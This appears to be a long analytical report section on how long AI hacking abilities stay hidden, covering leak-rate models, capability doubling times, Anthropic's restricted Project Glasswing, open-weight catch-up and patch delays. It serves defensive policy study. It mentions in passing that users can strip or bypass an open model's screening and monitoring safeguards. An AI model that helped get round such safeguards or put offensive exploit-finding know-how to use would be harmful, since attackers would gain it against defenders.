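Theft would raise the share of secret holders, because a developer's announcement would not reveal that a thief also had the ability. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that both companies' security is at or just below the third level of RAND's five-level scale. Reuters could not verify the report. Suppose that 90 of 100 first holders are developers, and that 18 of them each lose a model to a different state programme. Adding those 18 programmes to the 10 original secret holders would give 28 secret holders out of 118, and the mean wait would be about 10.7 months.

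So far, this section has measured when the public learns that a particular holder has an ability. If the public only wants to know whether any AI system has it, a rival's announcement also ends the lag. The public learned of public-key cryptography this way, long before GCHQ admitted to having it. The AI Security Institute puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If rivals took 5.5 months on average to match a state programme and then said so, they would raise the monthly rate of disclosure by about 0.18 and cut the 40-month wait to about 5 months. That may be optimistic, because the institute compared open models with publicly released closed ones, and a secret programme might be further ahead.

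### Rates from past cases

The documented cases give a rough check on the developer's rates. Counting from the earliest known date in each case, the public waited 28 days for Big Sleep, at least 90 for XBOW, 30 for Mythos Preview (up to the leak) and 26 for Astra (up to the firm designation). These waits total 174 days, or 5.7 months, and ended in three announcements and one leak. Dividing events by time gives 0.52 announcements and 0.17 leaks a month, or 0.70 events a month in total.

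The match with the example is not very reassuring. With only four events, the 95% confidence interval for the total rate is about 0.2 to 1.5 a month, or an average wait of three weeks to five months. The calculation also includes only lags that have ended. If one other developer had kept an ability secret for a year and was still keeping it, including those 12 months would lower the rate to 0.23 a month and raise the average wait to 4.4 months.

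### How long insiders keep secrets

One leak is too little to estimate a leak rate from, so it is tempting to borrow one from other kinds of secret. The best-known attempt is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not last. In the model, every insider has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in a year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. With N insiders, the yearly failure rate is

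φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is 1 − exp(−φt).

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out:

| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
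| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic testimony by the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The head counts are deliberately high, which makes each insider seem less likely to leak. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. The highest value of p is 60 times the lowest, so the three cases don't establish a typical value.

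If 1,000 people at a company knew of a model's ability, the lowest value of p would give an average of 245 years before a leak and the highest 4.6 years. Neither estimate is much use for secrets that last weeks, partly because of the formula. Grimes defines φ as an average number of failures per year but calculates it as 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is a probability and can't exceed 1. The average time to a leak therefore can't be less than a year, however many people know, yet the Mythos Preview draft got out within 30 days of general internal use.

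The fix is to add the insiders' leak rates. If they leak independently, the total is close to N × p, with no upper limit. At the FBI value, 5,000 insiders would produce about 1.2 leaks a year, or 0.10 a month, which is the developer's leak rate in the example. The state programme's 0.005 a month would take about 245 insiders at the FBI value, or about 14,700 at the PRISM value. These matches show that the example's leak rates are possible, but not that they are right, since almost any rate would match some combination of N and p.

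Critics found other faults as soon as the paper came out. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader called the paper's central equations flawed and the numbers fed into them "completely unsupportable". Another, Richard Tol, pointed out that statistical models with changing rates had existed since 1972. A writer in Little Atoms liked the premise that secrets involving huge numbers of people should leak, but not the mathematics built on it.

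The clearest error concerns secrets whose keepers die off. The original formula multiplies the whole elapsed time by the number of insiders alive at the end, so the chance that the secret has come out rises and then falls. That chance can't fall, because an exposed secret can't be hidden again. The restated model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* removes this error by adding up the rate over time, but it keeps the formula that caps φ at 1.

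Grimes accepts that using exposed secrets might make p too high, but thinks the inflated head counts more than offset this. That is plausible for PRISM, but less so for a small programme with careful vetting, the case that matters most for the mean lag. The model also assumes that the chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. The Mythos Preview leak was of a draft announcement, so its likelihood probably depended more on how near the launch was than on how many staff knew about the model.

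### Published estimates of the internal lead

Outsiders have also tried to estimate how far AI companies' private knowledge is ahead of the public's. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck asks how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a leading AI company. The median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the company staff he asked. He would like someone to do a proper survey.

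This isn't an estimate of the lag, because it covers everything relevant to AI safety, including how companies train models and how trustworthy their managers are, and because it describes a well-connected researcher who hears rumours that most defenders don't. Buck thinks company staff now learn what models can do only a little sooner than outsiders, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. OpenAI used to be slower. By his count, it kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, to itself for ten months.

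Some people in online discussions of AI assume that internal models are about six months ahead of released ones. Others say this isn't generally true, though an internal model may be several months ahead on a particular skill. One commenter used a remark by Anthropic's chief executive about when the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate a lag of two to nine months, depending on which version the executive meant and how long ago it was trained.

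| Developer's average wait | Total rate per month | Median, all holders | Mean, all holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (the example) | 0.65 | 1.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 2.5 months (Buck's guess) | 0.40 | 2.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 6 months (the forum figure) | 0.17 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |

The six-month figure is probably too long, because it measures the time until a model is released rather than announced. It would be a fair guess if companies stopped describing their models before releasing them. According to Inc. Russia, a November 2026 letter from AISI to the British prime minister warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Buck thinks the insiders' advantage will shrink while competition is close, but could grow much larger if one company pulls ahead by using its own AI for research.

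Official warnings are about attacks and don't give probabilities. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The cyber agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A planner could treat either warning as a reason to update estimates often, but neither gives a rate for the model.

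### When the rates are not constant

Announcements clearly don't happen at a constant rate. Companies plan launches, so the chance of an announcement is low for weeks and then very high on one day. If every developer announced after exactly 1.5 months, the mean for all holders would stay at 5.4 months, but the median would rise to 1.5 months, with almost no publicity before then.

A company that has said nothing for several months may also have decided to keep quiet. Suppose the developer's monthly announcement rate is 0.5 for three months and 0.05 afterwards, instead of staying at 0.5. The average wait before disclosure rises only from 1.5 to 2.0 months, but the chance that the developer is still silent after a year rises from 0.04% to 2.4%. The chance that a year-old secret belongs to a state programme falls from over 99% to 78%, so the confident conclusion about old secrets holds only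 if developers never change their minds. When rates change over time, the chance that a secret survives is exp(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly rates to date.

Even if each holder announced at a constant rate, the average rate among those who hadn't yet announced would fall over time, because the faster ones drop out first. In the example, it falls from 0.59 a month to about 0.03 after a year. A single rate fitted to the 5.4-month mean would predict that about 0.1% of abilities were still hidden after three years, but in the example 4% are.

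Events in late 2026 suggest that the rates are changing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI might not get to test the two companies' next models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI did publish results for two OpenAI models on 1 December, so this source of evidence still exists, but it depends on the companies' consent.

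In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that unreleased models had found weaknesses "in recent months" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in any particular program, but the companies faced the same kind of decision about making them public. They told the US government first, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld the exact discovery dates, so the public knows when this lag ended but not how long it lasted. Holders also don't always decide independently. The two companies might have announced at different times, but they spoke on the same day, with the government advising both.

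Forensic discovery may be speeding up. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Victims and investigators may have become better at spotting AI, or attackers may be using it more. Either would raise the chance that someone with the exploit-finding capability is caught, though the larger number of reported attacks would make a careful state programme somewhat harder to notice.

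Adding the rates still gives the right total if the routes affect each other, but subtracting one route's rate then gives the wrong estimate of the wait without that route. For example, a company may announce early because it fears a leak. If it sealed its file stores perfectly, its leak rate would drop to zero and its announcement rate might drop too, in which case the wait would lengthen by more than the table suggests.

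### From months to ability

A lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the time for ability to double is d months, then during a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The usual measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model can complete it with a given success rate. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for hacking tasks at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Institute's November 2025 estimate was 8 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 during a 6-month lag and 5.9 during a 12-month lag.

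For example, AISI's tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. If defenders' information described a system at that level and were six months old, the best system now would handle tasks of about 39 minutes. If the information were a year old, the best system would handle tasks of about 94 minutes.

Other measurements give different doubling times. Lyptus Research tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Computer Weekly reported in April that AISI's figure had fallen to four months.

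| Doubling time | 1.5-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months (AISI, as reported in April 2026) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

The choice of d hardly matters for a typical developer's lag, since ability grows by 10% to 30% in every row. For a lag of a year, the estimate varies almost threefold depending on d.

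The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but it has weaknesses. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. To keep results comparable, it also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which is low for recent models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster one. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

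The formula is also easy to misuse when an ability stays secret for a long time. For a state programme hidden for 40 months, it gives a factor of about 365. That factor compares the newest systems with the programme's own system on the day it first became able to find exploits. The programme's lead over public developers would be far smaller, because they would also have advanced during those 40 months.

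The average factor is also a poor summary, because growth compounds and a few long lags dominate it. With constant rates, the average is Λ / (Λ − 0.693/d), which is 1.29 for the developer in the example. If Λ is below 0.693/d, or 0.147 a month at d = 4.7, the average has no finite value. This applies to any holder whose average wait exceeds 6.8 months, including every state programme in the example. Real growth would slow at some point, but nobody knows when, so the average is not useful for planning. It is better to give the probability that a lag reaches a certain length. In the example, one in ten abilities would still be hidden after six months.

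Fast growth also makes the untested period harder to shorten. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, the latter in just over five hours, and that the test was beaten the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon of the best models would have roughly doubled while AISI was building the test. A tester who designs a test for today's best model will therefore be measuring a much stronger one by the time the test is ready. AISI says the Zero Energy results are a lower bound on what the two models can do, and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

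## What a head start gives defenders and how long it lasts

During the lag, whoever has the exploit-finding ability has an advantage. If an intelligence agency has it, defenders are exposed and don't know they are. But a developer can give its model to the people who maintain important software before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in 2026, and public records now cover the first six months.

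### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch page for *Project Glasswing* names twelve partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Most of them make operating systems, browsers, network equipment or security products that other organisations rely on. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received the model too. The partners were to use it for defensive work. Beyond the free credits, it cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic also promised $4 million to open-source security groups.

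IBM joined on 19 May. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June, again without naming them. Firms under Chinese or Russian control could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software could use only public models.

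Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of which they had not yet published. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of software it doesn't own. According to Lbath and colleagues, by 2 November maintainers had fixed the flaws in 464 of the 1,871 reports that a security firm reviewed before they were sent (25%), and in 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly (5%). Google's Big Sleep sends far fewer reports, and 82 of its 87 had led to fixes. The comparison is rough because the programmes search different software and their reports vary in quality. But Lbath and colleagues found three vendors that shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate after searching their own code. A head start is probably worth most to an organisation that controls the code it searches.

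### Firms with access compared with firms without

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the exclusion of Chinese firms to measure what the model added. He matched 177,104 flaws published since January 2024 to the firms whose products they affected. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms make many of the same kinds of products as the Glasswing firms, including phones, routers and operating systems.

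They had AI tools too, but weaker ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June. CAISI still placed it well behind the strongest closed American models. Mosk reports that GLM 5.2 scored 21.4 points on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. His study therefore measures the advantage of a leading model over weaker ones.

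The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures had tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half, the model would get credit for a doubling (3 / 1.5). Mosk's equation is

log(1 + N) = F + M + β × A

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month, and A is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before. F accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and M for anything that affects all firms in a given month. His estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. For a Glasswing firm that had published 29 flaws a month, this meant about 36 more.

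The size of the rise depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, assuming Glasswing firms were already on a rising trend | About 100% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | About 40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | None (−3%) |

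The 40% estimate covers only April and May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined the programme in June, so it does not necessarily undercut the main result. The rise against the Chinese firms was also modest at first, at about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second, compared with two months before access. Much of the 120% came in the summer, when the firms had had longer to search their code. Newer American models had also come out by then, and the Chinese firms could not use those either, so Mythos Preview may not explain the whole rise.

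The increase included flaws that could do the most damage, which rose about two and a half times. Flaws that can be found only by understanding what a program is meant to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that an automatic test can confirm.

Mosk also checked whether firms had been publishing old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have lengthened it. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month before access to 32 afterwards.

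Fixing did not slow down, at least for the 658 flaws that Mosk could examine, which the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme, had passed to software makers. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms relative to others. Suppliers of Linux systems, whose security teams had no access to the model, still released the median fix within a day of publication.

These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published, and there may be many. If 13 firms each publish 36 extra disclosures a month, the total is about 470 a month. At that pace, the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in the first month would take about 21 months to publish. It could take less time, since some of the flaws belong to partners outside the study and others may never need a CVE record.

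### A trace in the March records

The Glasswing firms' disclosures in March 2026 were nearly double their 2025 average. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but says many partners had already been using it for several weeks. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities therefore showed signs of the model before Anthropic announced it.

A defender could hardly have recognised the signal at the time. The 13 firms had published about 340 flaws a month since January 2024, out of roughly 3,800 for all firms. Another 300 or so in a month would have raised the total by about 8%, and until 7 April nobody outside knew which firms to watch. Even with the list of firms, the signal was weak. Mosk puts the March rise at about 43% relative to the Chinese firms, using February as the baseline, but in one earlier month the gap between the two groups had differed from February's by about as much in the other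 direction. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6 in early February, which offered a public explanation for the rise.

Analysts could now watch for such traces by tracking disclosures by large software makers, the share found by the makers' own staff, and the time between reserving and publishing a CVE number. This would have given little extra warning of Mythos Preview, because the complete March figures would have been available only a week before the announcement, and after the leak of 26 March. It would help more with a model that a developer shared with partners for many months without saying so.

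It would not help at all with attackers, who don't publish the flaws they find.

### Whether attackers lost anything

Publishing more flaws could give attackers more to use, so Mosk also counted attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already using at publication.

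The number of exploited flaws did not fall, however. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. That is 1.7% of roughly 380 disclosures a month. If disclosures rise by 120%, to about 835, the same 6.5 flaws would make up only 0.8%, even though no attacks had been prevented.

Mosk attributes the fall mainly to this dilution and calls it suggestive. His evidence weighs against the fear that the extra disclosures would set off a wave of attacks, since nothing indicates that attackers used the added flaws. But the counts are so small that he can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate change in either direction. Public exploit code for the firms' products increased by about two thirds, though much of it comes from researchers who publish demonstrations.

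The Chinese firms are also a poor comparison for attacks. The median delay between a flaw's publication and evidence that attackers have exploited it is 175 days for Chinese products and zero days for the Glasswing firms' products. In the main window, eight Chinese flaws had known attacks within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. When Mosk used the 26 large firms outside China as the comparison instead, the share of flaws exploited within three months again fell by about two thirds, but the fall in the share exploited within one month was not statistically significant.

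His method also assumes that the programme had no effect on the comparison firms. If attackers switched from a Microsoft product to a Chinese router, attacks on the comparison firms would rise, and the method would overstate how much safer the Glasswing firms had become.

Any real reduction in attacks would probably take longer to appear, because attackers had most likely prepared the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The Glasswing firms also see only about four zero-day attacks a month, or 24 in six months, so a fall to 18 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The study measures what software makers did but doesn't track whether their customers installed the fixes, and customers may be no safer until they do.

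### Where outside researchers went

Large companies pay outside researchers for reports of flaws, and Glasswing gave the companies' own staff a better tool than those researchers had. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, but about two and a half times as many in other firms' code outside China. The researchers were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they had changed targets rather than quit.

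This could spread the programme's benefit, because experienced people moved to software whose makers lacked the model. But the effect is small in absolute terms. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Mosk also warns that part of the decline may be the continuation of a drift that began in 2025.

Outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mainly because of newcomers who had not been credited in 2024. Lbath and colleagues saw a similar influx of first-time finders across the whole catalogue, which suggests that some of the newcomers used public AI models.

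### How long the lead lasts

Defenders lose their lead when attackers get a comparable model. The surest way for attackers to get one is an open-weight release, because the developer cannot take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October result for GLM 5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM 5.2. Lbath and colleagues measured the delay in two ways and cite CAISI's assessment of GLM 5.3.

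| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues, real software | From the first documented unattended discovery by any system to the first by an open-weight one | About 10 months; about 14 at expert reliability |
| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | Time for open models to reach closed models' scores on twelve security tests | About 8 months (5.4 to 10) |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3's combined score against earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
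| AISI | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM 5.3 against the best American models | About 4 months |

Lbath and colleagues treat their longest figures, 10 and 14 months, as upper bounds. These figures include the time it takes, after an open model comes out, for somebody to build a scaffold for it, find flaws, wait for confirmation and publish. The 14-month figure is also fragile, because if they set aside the earliest source at either end, they can say only that the delay was at least five months.

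Task length explains the spread in AISI's estimate. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM 5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated corporate attack that Mythos Preview had completed, GLM 5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In a long attack, a model must keep planning and recover from mistakes, so it can have the necessary hacking skills and still get stuck. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks and considers the simulations weaker evidence. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models' abilities.

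The gap has probably narrowed, since AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed by about four months on average in general ability since January 2026, so by its measures they are further behind in hacking than in other skills.

These figures all measure how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed. They don't show when one will match Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models follow the same trend six or seven months behind, one would reach Mythos Preview's level 13 or 14 months after its launch, in May or June 2027.

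Anthropic's browser-exploit test suggests a much earlier date, because GLM 5.3 came close to Mythos Preview (12% against 14%). If each model had 410 attempts, the true difference could range from GLM 5.3 leading by about 3 percentage points to Mythos Preview leading by about 7. Counting back CAISI's four months gives roughly the date of the Mythos Preview launch, which is consistent with the two models being nearly equal. Counting back Epoch AI's six to seven months gives the weeks around the release of Opus 4.6 in early February.

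The results can all be right if GLM 5.3 is unusually strong at some tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Such training should help most on tests that resemble the practice, which may include browser exploits, and less with a long search through unfamiliar code.

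Open models are also improving quickly. GLM 5.2 had scored 21.4 on ExploitBench when CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to release its weights at the end of July. GLM 5.3 followed in August.

Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. If it kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model from about 28 August. Counting from that date, organisations had very different amounts of time to prepare:

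| Who | First access to a model of roughly this strength | Days before anyone could download one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 185 |
| Glasswing launch partners | 7 April, and for many several weeks earlier | 143 or more |
| IBM | 19 May | 101 |
| The 150 or so organisations added later | 2 June | 87 |
| Z.ai's security partners | From 14 August | Up to 14 |
| Organisations with no special access | About 28 August | 0 |

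The launch partners had a head start of 143 days, or about 20 weeks. With their early access included, that is close to the 24 weeks that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' game. The June group had half as long. If GLM 5.3 is weaker than Anthropic's test suggests, every head start except Z.ai's lasted longer than the table shows.

### Whom a restriction protects

While the restriction lasts, critics of restricted access are only partly right that it moves the danger to everybody outside the programme. Attackers lack the model too, unless they have stolen it or built one as capable. Outsiders also benefit when a partner fixes something they use, so a hospital outside the programme still receives Microsoft's fixes. Attackers might turn to products that nobody has searched, as the outside researchers did, but no one has measured whether they have. Such a shift would also take time to detect,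 because attacks on Chinese products come to light slowly.

The disadvantage for those left out begins when a comparable model becomes available to everyone. In late August, a small router company and a criminal group could start searching the same router's code with the same model on the same day. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, every software maker would have been in that position almost five months sooner, including those whose products run on hundreds of millions of machines. The restriction was probably better than immediate release, even for many who were left out. Including more participants would have been better still, as long as it did not make theft or misuse much more likely.

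Free use of the model also does little to help a project that has too few people to fix its flaws. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as it promised in donations, and by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to them. Mosk expects fixing to become the bottleneck, and it already seems to be one for these projects.

Z.ai presented its release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control them. Hugging Face provided an example in July, when it used GLM 5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

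The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the disagreement that followed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another expert, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff to deploy an open model in an emergency, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital could do.

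An open release also removes most means of preventing misuse. Z.ai built in systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but users who have the files can remove or bypass such safeguards. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, Lbath and colleagues note that nobody has measured whether the identity checks on restricted models reduce misuse.

Foreign customers of a restricted model also depend on the decisions of both the developer and the developer's government. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes how Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after Washington blocked foreign access. Defenders who had built their work around the model lost it through no fault of their own, an experience that makes open models look more attractive.

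How much a restriction helps defenders also depends on what attackers need. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, and that a private model able to help at every stage of an intrusion could transform it. If he is right, the release that mattered for ordinary criminals was GLM 5.2, which became available to download in June, and restricting Mythos Preview did little to protect their victims. The restriction mattered more against attackers who would have used Mythos Preview to write new exploits for browsers and operating systems.

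Anthropic alone could not decide how long that protection lasted, because a head start ends once any developer publishes a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), but it did not end the defenders' lead because OpenAI also restricted access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the lasting registration requirements at Anthropic and OpenAI with Z.ai's two-week delay. Z.ai's release may have ended the lead, although Mythos Preview itself was still restricted.

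## How the lag compares with the time it takes to patch

The Glasswing launch partners' 143-day head start helped the public only if software makers fixed the flaws and customers installed the fixes in that time. Both steps are slow, and the longer the lag delays a warning, the less time is left for them.

### From report to fix

The longest consistent record of patch times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that gives software makers 120 days to fix each flaw. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The surge in disclosures in 2026 has not noticeably changed that. The latest quarter has the highest median in the series, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixes.

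These medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed, so a maker that promptly fixed ten reported flaws and ignored a hundred would look fast. The sample also contains no advisory that credits an AI system, so it shows how makers handle ordinary reports.

Google's Chrome developers are quicker. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report credited an AI system, they fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days, perhaps because those reports came with better proof or described more serious flaws.

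Whether a flaw gets fixed depends a lot on how the report arrives. Developers fixed 71% of reports from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs automated tests as part of a project's own routine, within 90 days. The rate was 93% for Google's Project Zero, which sends a few carefully checked reports. But Linux kernel developers fixed only 26% of reports from syzbot, an automated tester, within 90 days. That figure covers 2019 to 2023, so low fix rates are older than AI bug-finding. Patch the Planet, a 2026 programme listed by the security firm Trail of Bits, has reached a fix rate of 24%, close to the rate for Anthropic's reviewed reports.

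Some software makers can patch much faster than usual. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to stronger models and better methods of steering them and filtering their output. Mozilla also has paid staff who know the code, which many open-source projects lack.

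### From fix to installation

Lbath and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach report, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so organisations should have repaired them first.

Automatic updates speed up patching, but many machines remain vulnerable for weeks. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. If a constant share of the remaining machines updated each day, then 90 days after the fix about 10% would still be vulnerable with silent updates and 22% with manual ones.

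The constant rate underestimates how long the slowest machines take to patch. It implies that manual updating reaches 90% of machines in about four and a half months, but an older study found that large organisations could need more than six months. At the fast end, Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service offers an update to 90% of a customer's enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11.

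If a maker takes 96 to 119 days to produce a fix, and its users take another 27 to 41 days to install it on half their machines, the whole process takes roughly 123 to 160 days. The launch partners' head start falls in the middle of that range, so for a typical flaw found on the first day, about half the machines would have had the fix by the time anyone could download GLM 5.3.

### Whether attacks come sooner

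The average time to exploit reported by Mandiant fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The first 58 days of that 70-day fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

Other records show no such trend. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time from record to listing was 2 to 5 days, and CISA had listed 24% to 30% of these flaws by the day of the record. VulnCheck also finds no change in the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of disclosure. Public exploit code has appeared slightly later, after a median of 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days in earlier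 years.

Both sets of figures can be right, because extreme cases affect a mean much more than a median. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after the fix, and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the fix and the median is 5 days. The mean can therefore shift a lot if investigators trace a single attack back a few months further.

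The measures also end at different points, Mandiant's at the attack and CISA's at the listing, which comes later. A flaw that attackers used three months before the public notice counts as two days in the catalogue if CISA listed it two days after the notice. The 90-day window also removes the slowest cases. One flaw that attackers first used 600 days after the fix would add 60 days to the average for ten flaws, so part of the early drop in Mandiant's average may reflect fewer such late attacks.

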